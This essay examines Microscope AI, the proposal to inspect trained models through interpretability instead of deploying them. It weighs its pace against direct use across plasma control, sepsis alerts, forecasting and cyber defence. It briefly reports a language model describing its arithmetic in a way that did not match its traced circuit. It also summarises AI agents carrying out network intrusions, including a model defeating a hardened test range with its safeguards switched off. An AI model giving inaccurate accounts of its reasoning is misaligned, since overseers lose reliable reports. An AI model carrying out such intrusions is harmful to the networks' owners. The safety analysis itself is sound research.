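# Microscope AI and the pace of human understanding: can studying models compete with deploying them?

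## What studying a model instead of deploying it means

Microscope AI is a proposal for benefiting from a powerful machine-learning model without deploying it. A developer trains the model in order to inspect what it has learned, and people then act on what they find instead of using the model's outputs or actions. The idea comes from researchers who study how neural networks work internally. It entered the debate on AI safety in 2019 as an alternative to building agents, which are systems that take actions in the world.

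Microscope AI is attractive because a model that never answers a customer, writes software or runs a laboratory has fewer ways to do harm. Its weakness is that it is slow. Most developers prefer direct use, which means putting a model's outputs or actions to work without first understanding how it produced them. In a study-only programme, a laboratory or state would train or obtain models and only inspect them. It would have to wait for people to understand something before it could gain anything, while its rivals would not.

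### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Programmers write the recipe but not the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error. A network that becomes good at predicting the next word of a text has usually learned a fair amount of grammar, geography and arithmetic, because all of these help with prediction. Nobody entered this knowledge, and it is spread across the parameters in a form that no person can simply read off. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

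Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out what a trained network represents and computes. Studying single neurons, the small units whose activity the network calculates between input and output, mostly works poorly because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated (researchers call such neurons polysemantic). This seems to happen partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns inside a network, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something recognisable, such as the colour blue or a motif in a protein. Barez and colleagues set two tests for a feature. Its activity should predict that the concept is present, and raising or suppressing that activity should change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

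A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. At any given point in a model, that activity is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the model's activity, each d is one pattern in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that pattern for the given input. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. The label is a guess until somebody tests it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted patterns may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model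 does.

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic, as it adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum and arrives at "near 92". The other handles only the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two routes produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the circuit they had traced.

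Such a circuit starts as a hypothesis, which researchers test by interfering with the model. The same group studied how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, but the example is a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

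Researchers learned about the model from the addition and Dallas circuits, but nobody learned any arithmetic or geography from them. For microscope AI to work, people must also learn something new about the world by inspecting a model.

### The proposal in two steps

The fullest statement comes from Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which he wrote as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. His version has two steps:

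1. Train a predictive model on data that one wants to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation, meaning that it is not searching for the choices that best serve some goal.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

The second step rests on a claim by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah argues that a model that has learned to predict data has reorganised it into a more accessible form, so anyone who understands the model must also understand the data to some extent. He compared the network to a telescope, whose user learns a little about the telescope itself but much more about the stars.

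Hubinger had introduced the idea to safety researchers the year before, under the forum name evhub, in a long post about Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The post uses Google Translate as an example. Someone who pastes in a sentence gets a translation but learns almost nothing about either language. A microscope would be an interface that gave them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the same system.

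Microscope AI contrasts with what safety researchers call an oracle, a system that people question and whose answers they use. In the comments under the post, a reader named Ofer observed that the two might not differ in training. On his reading, a model counts as a microscope because of how people use it afterwards. A study-only programme may therefore have a model on its servers that its owner, or a thief, could put to direct use at short notice.

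People can also learn from a model's outputs without looking inside it, as go players have. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed evhub's post on the same forum, noted that strong go programs had changed how people play, because players studied the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. As far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about go from the programs' internals, though a few researchers had tried to visualise them. He was unsure whether this was for lack of trying. His observation is several years old and covers one game, but it raises a possibility the proposal tends to leave out, that studying what a model does may sometimes teach people more, and sooner, than studying how it does it.

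The 2019 post allows people to use a model's insights "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way", while the 2020 paper has the insights guide human decisions. Only the 2020 version, which is stricter and more distinctive, makes every use of the insights wait for human understanding. Automating the path from a model's internals to action would be faster, but it would give up much of the reason for preferring Microscope AI.

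### Two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger judges all eleven of his proposals by safety and by two kinds of competitiveness, because he thinks a safe method is little better than doing nothing if it is too uncompetitive for anyone to use.

Training competitiveness is whether a proposed way of making advanced AI costs no more than the alternatives. Hubinger's own test is slightly looser. He asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do, including filling economic roles. A method can pass one test and fail the other, for example by cheaply producing a model that nobody can use for anything valuable.

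Hubinger thought it likely that developers could competitively train the powerful predictors microscope AI needs, and pointed to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as evidence. He left open how much effort it would take to extract the predictors' knowledge, which he expected to depend heavily on the quality of the tools. His view on training has held up. The extraction question is still unsettled, and the trend since then is not encouraging. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap", in which models' capabilities have grown exponentially while methods for explaining them have lagged behind. They add that detailed analysis of a model's mechanisms takes researcher time as well as computing power, and slows down each round of experiments. A company that deploys its models can skip this analysis, but a programme that only studies them has no product without it.

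Hubinger thinks performance is perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. The approach doesn't use agents, so better-informed people have to do the work agents would otherwise have done. Whether that is enough depends on the task, and he is more hopeful about tasks that require a few weighty decisions than about those that require many minor ones.

Hubinger's safety assessment also matters for speed. Under the first step of the proposal, developers must halt if they find the model optimising. But Hubinger doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between modelling the world and optimising within it, since a model that can identify the best action in some situation must be running some kind of search to find it. If the line is blurred, careful developers will either stop often or have to debate each time whether to stop, and both use up the lead that training competitiveness is supposed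 to protect.

### Olah's concession

Chris Olah, the best-known advocate of microscope AI, generally agreed that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He also mostly accepted the essayist Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools. Olah named four ways in which interpretability could make AI safer and ranked microscopes as the least important. He was mostly betting on the other three: auditing models before release, designing models deliberately with an understanding of why they work, and giving models feedback on their reasoning as well as their answers.

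These are Hubinger's words, and he warns at the start of the post that everything in it is his interpretation of what Olah believes. Olah replied in the comments that he found it "a pretty accurate description of my present views", so the concession can fairly be treated as his position in 2019. He also wrote that Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI" and that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

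The post describes two developments, either of which might open a path without agents. One is much better interpretability tools. The other is a shift in machine-learning research from chasing benchmark scores by trial and error towards understanding models, with a large share of the field cataloguing what existing networks contain instead of building new ones. Even if the field does not change, the largest AI coalition might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time if the tools are really good and it has a strong lead over the next largest, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe. Microscopes would still not be competitive, but the lead would let the coalition use a slower method for a while.

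How far the tools can improve depends on what kinds of concepts models use. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand, middling ones to be muddled, and stronger ones to become clearer again as their concepts sharpened, up to roughly human ability. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien, useful to anyone who could absorb them but increasingly hard to understand. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human description, and they call the study of such concepts underexplored. This is a difficulty for microscope AI, which aims to give people knowledge they don't already have, because some of the most valuable knowledge may be the hardest to learn. Filan doubted that models would become easier to understand even as they approached human ability. He argued that a network may well use concepts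 people would find easy without the available tools being able to reveal them, much as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain.

Olah himself gave a small example of trial and error producing better results than understanding. His team spent considerable time studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature that all formed in one place. They concluded that adding neurons there might help with that one ability. Meanwhile, somebody else added a bunch of layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Both sides were trying to design better models rather than learn about the world, but they worked the way a study-only programme and its rivals would.

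### From a trained model to an action

Splitting the work of a study-only programme into five stages makes its pace easier to judge. First, the programme obtains a model, by training one or getting access to one. Second, researchers extract candidate claims from the model's internals. Third, they confirm the claims against something other than the model, such as an experiment or fresh data. Fourth, people learn the results well enough to reason with them. Fifth, somebody acts on the results by changing a treatment, a design or a policy. A confirmed finding is a claim about the world that comes from inspecting a model and is supported by an independent test or experiment. The programme's insight throughput is the number of confirmed findings that people understand and can act on in a year.

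*Glyph* (2026), a system for drawing interpretable concepts from clinical data, shows why extraction and confirmation, which are easily confused, need to be kept separate. Its developers took concepts that had a significant association with some future disease, generated a description of each, and counted a concept as interpretable if its description could be used to tell cases apart with at least 75% accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6% passed. At two outside hospitals, 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations held up. The developers had expected high figures because radiology reports describe clinical findings in plain words. A description that holds up at another hospital shows researchers what the concept stands for, but whether the concept helps explain the disease needs a separate test.

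When the five stages run steadily, their combined output equals the rate of the slowest stage. The delay between starting on a model and acting on a finding is the sum of the times the five stages take. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and count only findings that make it through all five stages.

| Stage | Capacity (findings a year) | Time taken (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | 1,000 | 6 |
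| Extract | 300 | 2 |
| Confirm | 40 | 8 |
| Learn | 60 | 5 |
| Act | 100 | 3 |

This programme delivers 40 findings a year, each about 24 months after work on the model began. A large advance in interpretability can leave that pace almost unchanged. If better tools double the rate of extraction to 600 claims a year, the programme still delivers 40 findings, and untested claims pile up faster. Halving the time that extraction takes shortens the delay only from 24 months to 23. If the programme doubles its capacity for confirmation instead, output rises only to 60, because learning is then the slowest stage.

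People also slow down a rival that uses its models directly, so the same arithmetic applies. The rival skips extraction and learning, but it may still have to test what the model proposes, and somebody still has to build the factory or treat the patients. Suppose the same invented figures apply to these remaining stages. If the rival must test proposals as thoroughly as the study-only programme does, it acts after 17 months and delivers 40 results a year. The programme matches that output but runs seven months behind. If nobody requires a test, as with work whose success is immediately obvious, the rival acts after nine months and delivers 100 results a year. The programme is then 15 months behind, with less than half the output. A coalition with a one-year lead could accept the seven-month delay and stay ahead, but not the 15-month delay. These figures leave out any speed the rival gains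 by using its models to improve its own research, which would widen the gap in both cases over time.

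## Which uses of AI can wait for human understanding

How much a study-only programme loses by being slow depends on what people want the AI for. A government choosing a design for a fusion reactor can wait seven months, or even fifteen, to make a better-informed decision, but the controller inside the reactor has to act again within a fraction of a millisecond.

### Deadlines and numbers

Two measures do most of the sorting. One is the deadline, meaning the time between the moment a decision becomes necessary and the moment it is too late to matter. The other is the number of decisions of the same kind that somebody has to make in a year. If a person needs time t for each decision, the deadline is D, there are N decisions a year, and the available staff can work H hours a year, then people can make the decisions themselves only when

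t ≤ D and N × t ≤ H

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and spends ten minutes on each decision makes 12,000 decisions a year. A million decisions a year would take about 83 people, whose wages may exceed what the decisions are worth.

Hubinger preferred using microscope AI for a few important decisions rather than many minor ones, because keeping a person involved is fairly cheap only when there are few decisions. Human decision-makers may even command a market premium if other people find them easier to negotiate with. He thought microscope AI was unlikely to help with fine motor control, where decisions must be made too quickly for a person, and more promising for AI research and the job of a chief executive.

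AI research is hard to classify as a use that can or can't wait for human understanding. Choosing which line of research to fund is a decision made once every several months, but carrying out the research involves thousands of small choices about code and experiments. Most jobs mix both kinds of decision, so it makes more sense to classify decisions than occupations.

Both conditions concern the time it takes to apply understanding. But people can also spend years understanding something once and then build it into a machine that applies it a million times a day. Hubinger suggested that microscope AI could give people the knowledge to safely build other systems for the tasks it cannot do. This is the best reply to the objection that studying models is too slow, and it means that a short deadline does not by itself show that a use cannot wait for human understanding.

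### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to keep plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes a learned controller for an American tokamak.

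In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical score. On the real machine, the network read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Other processing took up half of each cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline (the goal was 2 cm) and 0.62 kiloamps in its electrical current (the goal was 5 kiloamps).

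No person could take part in that loop, and none did before neural networks. In the conventional method, engineers calculate the coil currents in advance, then design separate feedback loops that correct the plasma's position and current as it drifts. Degrave and colleagues describe these controllers as usually effective, but say that each new plasma shape requires substantial engineering effort, whereas their own method generally needed one to three days of training. For example, they held two separate droplets of plasma in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds, which they thought existing methods could probably do only after great investment.

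So in this case the learned controller saves design time, and engineers who understand the plasma can already meet the deadline with ordinary software. But the saving is growing. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports that training for new tasks became at least three times faster, with up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation. Learned control has also spread. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on it for at least five other tokamaks.

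Engineers can also learn from such a controller. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, the network produced a less elongated plasma, which removes the vertical instability. It also drove the plasma current with a varying mix of two sets of coils that existing designs typically control separately. An engineer could build either idea into a conventional controller. As with the go players, though, people noticed these things by watching what the network did, without having to look inside it.

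### Turning a network into a decision tree

Rather than picking out single ideas, engineers can try to move a whole learned skill into software that they can check. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a method called VIPER. Its product is a decision tree, a branching series of comparisons ("is the ball more than 3 units left of the paddle?") that ends in an action. The method works as follows:

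1. Train a neural network on the task until it performs well.
2. Run the network in a simulator and record each situation together with the action the network chose.
3. Give each situation a weight according to how much a bad choice there would cost.
4. Draw a new set of examples in proportion to those weights, and fit a decision tree to them.
5. Run the tree in the simulator, label the situations it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen, and add them to the data.
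6. Repeat from the third step, then keep whichever tree does best on fresh trials.

The fifth step is necessary because an imperfect tree makes mistakes and drifts into situations the network never encountered. The weight in the third step is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual, and the minimum is the value of Q for the worst available action. Suppose that in a ball game the expected score is 20. While the ball is far away, the worst move might lower this to 19.9, giving a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lower it to 19, giving a weight of 1, so the second situation appears ten times as often in the examples. The tree then uses more of its branches for situations where the choice of action matters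 most. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (branching points and endpoints) for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues compared the trees with the networks they came from on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
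| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Making a two-legged figure run | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The trees kept the maximum possible score on the three easy tasks and lost about 4% on the running task. But when the researchers ran a program to search for any starting position from which the simplified Pong tree would lose, it found one. With the ball near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not fail in that position, so copying it had introduced a fault that ordinary play had not revealed. The researchers added one node to the tree, ran the search again, and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

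Proofs of this kind are the main reason to prefer a tree. A different check measured how much the situation could change before the chosen action changed. This check took under three seconds per case for the Pong tree. For a comparable neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four cases and was still unfinished after an hour on the fifth.

The proof that the tree never loses depends on knowing the game's rules. The researchers had written the equations for simplified Pong themselves, but they had no such equations for the commercial game, so they could not prove that the tree always wins there. They also had to supply positions and speeds rather than raw images, so a person had already decided which information mattered.

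It is debatable whether such a tree amounts to human understanding. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind a single action, but that people cannot do a deep tree's computation themselves. Smaller trees might help, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Even so, VIPER copies the network's choices without explaining why they are good. On a strict reading of microscope AI, this still counts as using the network directly, even though a tree carries out its choices. But the tree is fixed, and engineers can test it thoroughly before they install it. A study-only programme would need to decide early whether that is enough, because a rule against copying outputs would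 exclude one of the quickest ways to meet a short deadline.

### Patients and weather

Hospitals face a milder version of the same problem with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can become fatal within hours. A doctor has time to think about one patient but can't watch every patient continuously. A hospital with 500 patients that reassessed each of them every 15 minutes would make 48,000 assessments a day.

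A fixed rule can handle much of this work. Clinicians have long used scores that add points for signs such as fast breathing or low blood pressure, and a computer can calculate such a score instantly. If researchers found in a model some combination of test results that gives earlier warning, and a trial confirmed it, a hospital could add it to the score. Doctors would then only have to respond to the alerts. The finding might take years, but the hospital could use it for every patient after that.

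A short score may lose some accuracy because it leaves out weak signals that a large model could combine. It may also give wrong results when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment or a new disease arrives. A neural network trained on old records has the same weakness unless somebody retrains it, so new conditions favor the network mainly when retraining it is faster than revising the score. Retraining could well be faster for an unfamiliar disease.

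Short-range weather forecasting is harder to prepare for. A two-hour rain forecast loses its value within those two hours, and forecasters need a new one for every district. They also can't look up the answer in a table of past weather, because there are too many possible states of the atmosphere and a small difference between two similar days can grow into a large one. Even a crude description that sorts air pressure at 100 places into ten levels allows 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

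Instead of relying on a learned model, forecasters can use physics simulations, which calculate tomorrow's weather from equations that hold even on days unlike any seen before. Knowledge from a learned model could improve those equations, for instance in how they treat clouds, and a general law, unlike a list of cases, can be applied to new conditions. But finding a better equation may take a long time, and meanwhile a learned model can supply forecasts without any explanation. A weather service that refused to run one would lose any advantage the model had in speed or accuracy.

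### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a plasma or the weather, computer intruders change their behaviour to defeat the people studying them, and they are fast. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These are the vendor's own figures and cover criminal intrusions in general, not only those that used AI.

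AI agents add to the pressure. ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July 2026, connects language models to existing hacking tools so that the models can plan and carry out an intrusion. *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that in one campaign Google investigated, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. A Russian news article, *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), cites CrowdStrike's account of another agent, used against medical organisations in Argentina, which changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it.

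The Russian article also describes how the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure responded to such an attack. Staff detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, but then took 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine to contain the attack. An intruder working at the usual pace of Google's ARTEX campaign would have had deep access about a day before they finished. People who have to work out what to do during an attack are too slow, even if they understand it well afterwards.

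Defences prepared in advance do help. Microsoft notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* that ARTEX relies on known techniques, and Google saw automated protection on individual machines stop some intruders from spreading. Defenders can also use AI before an attack. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes having models search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes. This uses the models' outputs directly, but an engineer can check a reported mistake before fixing it, and no model has to be running when an attack comes.

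AISI has since tested how well a prepared defence holds up by itself. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

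Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The agents received only an objective, and they reached it by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level of cyber risk if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. This is one reason developers restrict the release of such models.

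The test has several weaknesses as evidence about real networks. AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off, a standard Windows protection for passwords was not running, and an error in the network's setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network during the attack. The result shows that fixed defences can fail against a persistent model, but it doesn't show that a defending model would have stopped the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

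Still, there is reason to expect prepared rules to weaken against attackers. The proof for simplified Pong covered every path the ball could take under known equations, but an attacker looks for whatever the defender's equations left out and can try again after each failure. Rules that identify attacks by their appearance are especially fragile. Microsoft observed that ARTEX users can vary details such as their network address to get past fixed signatures. Rules that remove a route, for example by disconnecting a machine that doesn't need the internet, are sturdier because they don't require the defender to guess what the attacker will look like.

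Preparation also goes out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, attackers' models can handle tasks about six times as long by the end of a year spent developing a defence. Models released after the estimate exceeded the trend. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). A programme that only studied models could help make networks more secure, but it could hardly produce new understanding that quickly.

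A defender without a running model can still program the network to cut off any machine that behaves oddly. This works within seconds, but it shuts out legitimate users whenever the rule is wrong. That may be acceptable for a research archive, but a hospital or power company would find it much harder to tolerate, so it has a stronger case for running a model that can tell an attack from an unusual working day.

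### Sorting the uses

The table applies this reasoning to eleven uses. The deadlines are rough, and the classes are judgements that can change with circumstances. Plasma control, for example, would move to the last class if operators wanted to try new shapes faster than engineers could prepare controllers for them.

| Use | Deadline | Number of decisions | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a company's strategy | Weeks to months | A few a year | Can wait | People can study each choice |
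| Choosing research directions | Months | A few a year | Can wait | A better choice can repay the delay |
| Selecting a target for a new drug | Months to years | A few a year | Can wait | Laboratory tests take longer still |
| Designing a fusion reactor | Years | Few, but costly to reverse | Can wait | Construction allows time for study |
| Controlling a plasma in a planned shape | 0.1 milliseconds | 10,000 a second | Can be prepared in advance | Engineers know the physics and the target |
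| Raising sepsis alerts | Minutes to hours | Thousands a day | Can be prepared in advance | A score can cover recurring signs |
| Processing routine insurance claims | Days | Millions a year | Can be prepared in advance | Most cases fit known rules, and staff can take the rest |
| Closing known routes into a network | Hours to days | Many, mostly repetitive | Can be prepared in advance | The rule holds whoever attacks |
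| Responding to an attacker who adapts | Seconds to minutes | Unpredictable | Needs a running model | Fixed responses invite a way round, and cutting off machines is a costly fallback |
| Forecasting rain for the next two hours | Minutes | Thousands of places, many times a day | Needs a running model | Weather does not repeat, though physics simulations offer a fallback |
| Controlling a robot in unfamiliar homes | Milliseconds | Many a second | Needs a running model | Nobody can list the situations beforehand |

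## When a prediction is enough and when an explanation is needed

Time to study a model is useful only if an explanation gives people something that a good prediction does not. A prediction describes an unobserved case, while an explanation identifies what produces the outcome, so that people can work out what would happen if something changed. People running a study-only programme give up predictions in the hope of finding explanations, so they need to know where explanations are worth more and whether an accurate model contains any.

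### One dataset, two analyses

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record held 19 measurements. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time, so a useful model has to do better.

Breiman first tried logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of death. Doctors like it because the weights seem to show what matters. The model was wrong about 17.4% of the patients not used to fit it, and its weights suggested that measurements 7 and 11 mattered most. But when he refitted it with only those two, the error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than assuming that everyone lives.

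Breiman then used a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their predictions by vote. Its error was 12.3%. Nobody can follow a vote among so many trees, so he shuffled the values of one measurement among patients and recorded how much the error grew, then did the same for each of the others. Shuffling measurements 12 and 17 increased the error most. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. An earlier analysis had found no stable set of important measurements because either of these two could replace the other, so each kept dropping out when the other was present.

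In the dataset's list, measurement 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and measurement 17 is albumin, a protein made by the liver. Ascites and low albumin are both signs of a failing liver. They help a doctor see which patients are in danger, but draining the fluid would not repair the liver. The forest predicted outcomes better than the regression and showed more accurately which measurements carry information, but it did not show what to treat.

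Breiman divided statistical modelling into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, estimate its parameters and interpret them. He put 98% of statisticians in this group. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on new cases. He complained that data modellers' conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may be nothing like nature's. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand where it comes from, which is also the order Microscope AI follows.

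Breiman himself described a difficulty with this advice. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions, with about the same error but different pictures of the data. Researchers who inspected only one might mistake an accident of training for a fact about the world. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) suggest that an explanation in medical imaging is more likely to reflect the disease if several independent models agree on it. This remedy requires paying to train and inspect several models, and it is only partial, because models trained on the same flawed records could still share the same mistake.

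### Why a false model can predict better

It is natural to assume that the most accurate model must also be closest to the truth. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why this doesn't follow. She uses "explaining" for testing causal hypotheses and "predicting" for estimating new observations, and says that the two aims differ in four ways:

- An explanatory model represents causes, while a predictive model needs only associations.
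- Researchers build an explanatory model from a theory, but often build a predictive one from the data.
- Explanatory work tests hypotheses that already exist, while predictive work looks ahead to new cases.
- Explanatory work tries to minimise bias, while predictive work minimises the combined error from bias and variance.

The last difference is mathematical. For a new case with known inputs x, the expected squared error of a prediction is

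E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Y is the outcome and f̂ is the fitted model. Var(Y) is the noise that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for example by leaving out a real cause. Var(f̂(x)) is how much the prediction would vary from sample to sample.

A false model can predict better than a true one when data is scarce. Suppose noise contributes 100 to the error of any model. A model with every true cause has no bias, but it must estimate many weights from little data, so its variance is 12 and its total error is 112. A simpler model wrongly leaves out a weak cause. Its bias of 2 adds 4 when squared, but its variance is only 5, so its total error is 109. With ten times as much data, both variances shrink to about a tenth, and the true model predicts better, with an error of about 101.2 compared with 104.5 for the simpler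 one.

Shmueli gives a general condition for linear models. If the outcome really depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, then leaving out x₂ improves prediction on average when

σ² > β₂² × S

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and S is the total variation in x₂ that x₁ does not explain. The condition holds when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the inputs are closely correlated, or the sample is small. Developers train large AI models on so much data that this reason for preferring a false model may often be weak. The other three differences remain, because more data does not make an association causal.

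Shmueli's examples from online auctions show how explanation and prediction lead to different models of the same thing. An explanatory study concluded that sellers' feedback ratings affect prices and that longer auctions raise them on average. It left out the number of bidders because that number and the price are determined together. Someone forecasting the final price halfway through an auction would use the number of bidders so far, along with the path of the price. Such forecasts cannot establish causes, but Shmueli thinks some of them capture competition between bidders, which nobody can measure directly. She also suggests using a good predictor as a benchmark for theories. If a theory predicts almost as well as the best available model, there may be little left to discover, but if it predicts much worse, the theory is probably missing something.

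### Asking for both

Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, argue that accuracy and interpretability complement but cannot replace each other when people evaluate an explanation. Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, build on this argument by proposing a framework. As the Penn Computational Social Science Lab summarises it, the framework has four kinds of work: describing a situation, estimating the effect of changing it, forecasting outcomes in similar situations, and using causal relationships to predict outcomes nobody has yet seen. The last kind, called integrative modelling, is rare.

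For example, an economist might estimate from an experiment in one city how a higher bus fare changes the number of passengers. Ordinary explanatory work could stop there. Integrative work would use the estimate to predict passenger numbers in another city after a larger fare increase, and publish the prediction beforehand. If the prediction failed, the explanation would need revising, even if it fitted the first city perfectly. The lab's summary recommends testing across settings in this way, alternating between predictive and explanatory models, labelling the kind of claim a study makes, and registering analyses in advance.

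A study-only programme could adopt the same standard. It would treat a description of what a model has learned as confirmed only after people had used that description to predict something in a setting the model's training data did not cover. This would slow confirmation, which may already be the slowest stage, but it would catch patterns that exist only in the training data.

### Proteins and weather

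Some of the most valuable scientific models came without a short explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical backbone error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Biologists can use a predicted structure to plan an experiment or find where a drug might bind, and they can check it against laboratory measurements when a decision depends on it.

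AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, but it doesn't show the steps by which the chain folds or give people a compact rule for working out the shape from the sequence. A biologist who wants to know why a chain sometimes misfolds still has to study the folding process. But many researchers needed only the shape, and waiting for a theory of folding would have needlessly delayed their work.

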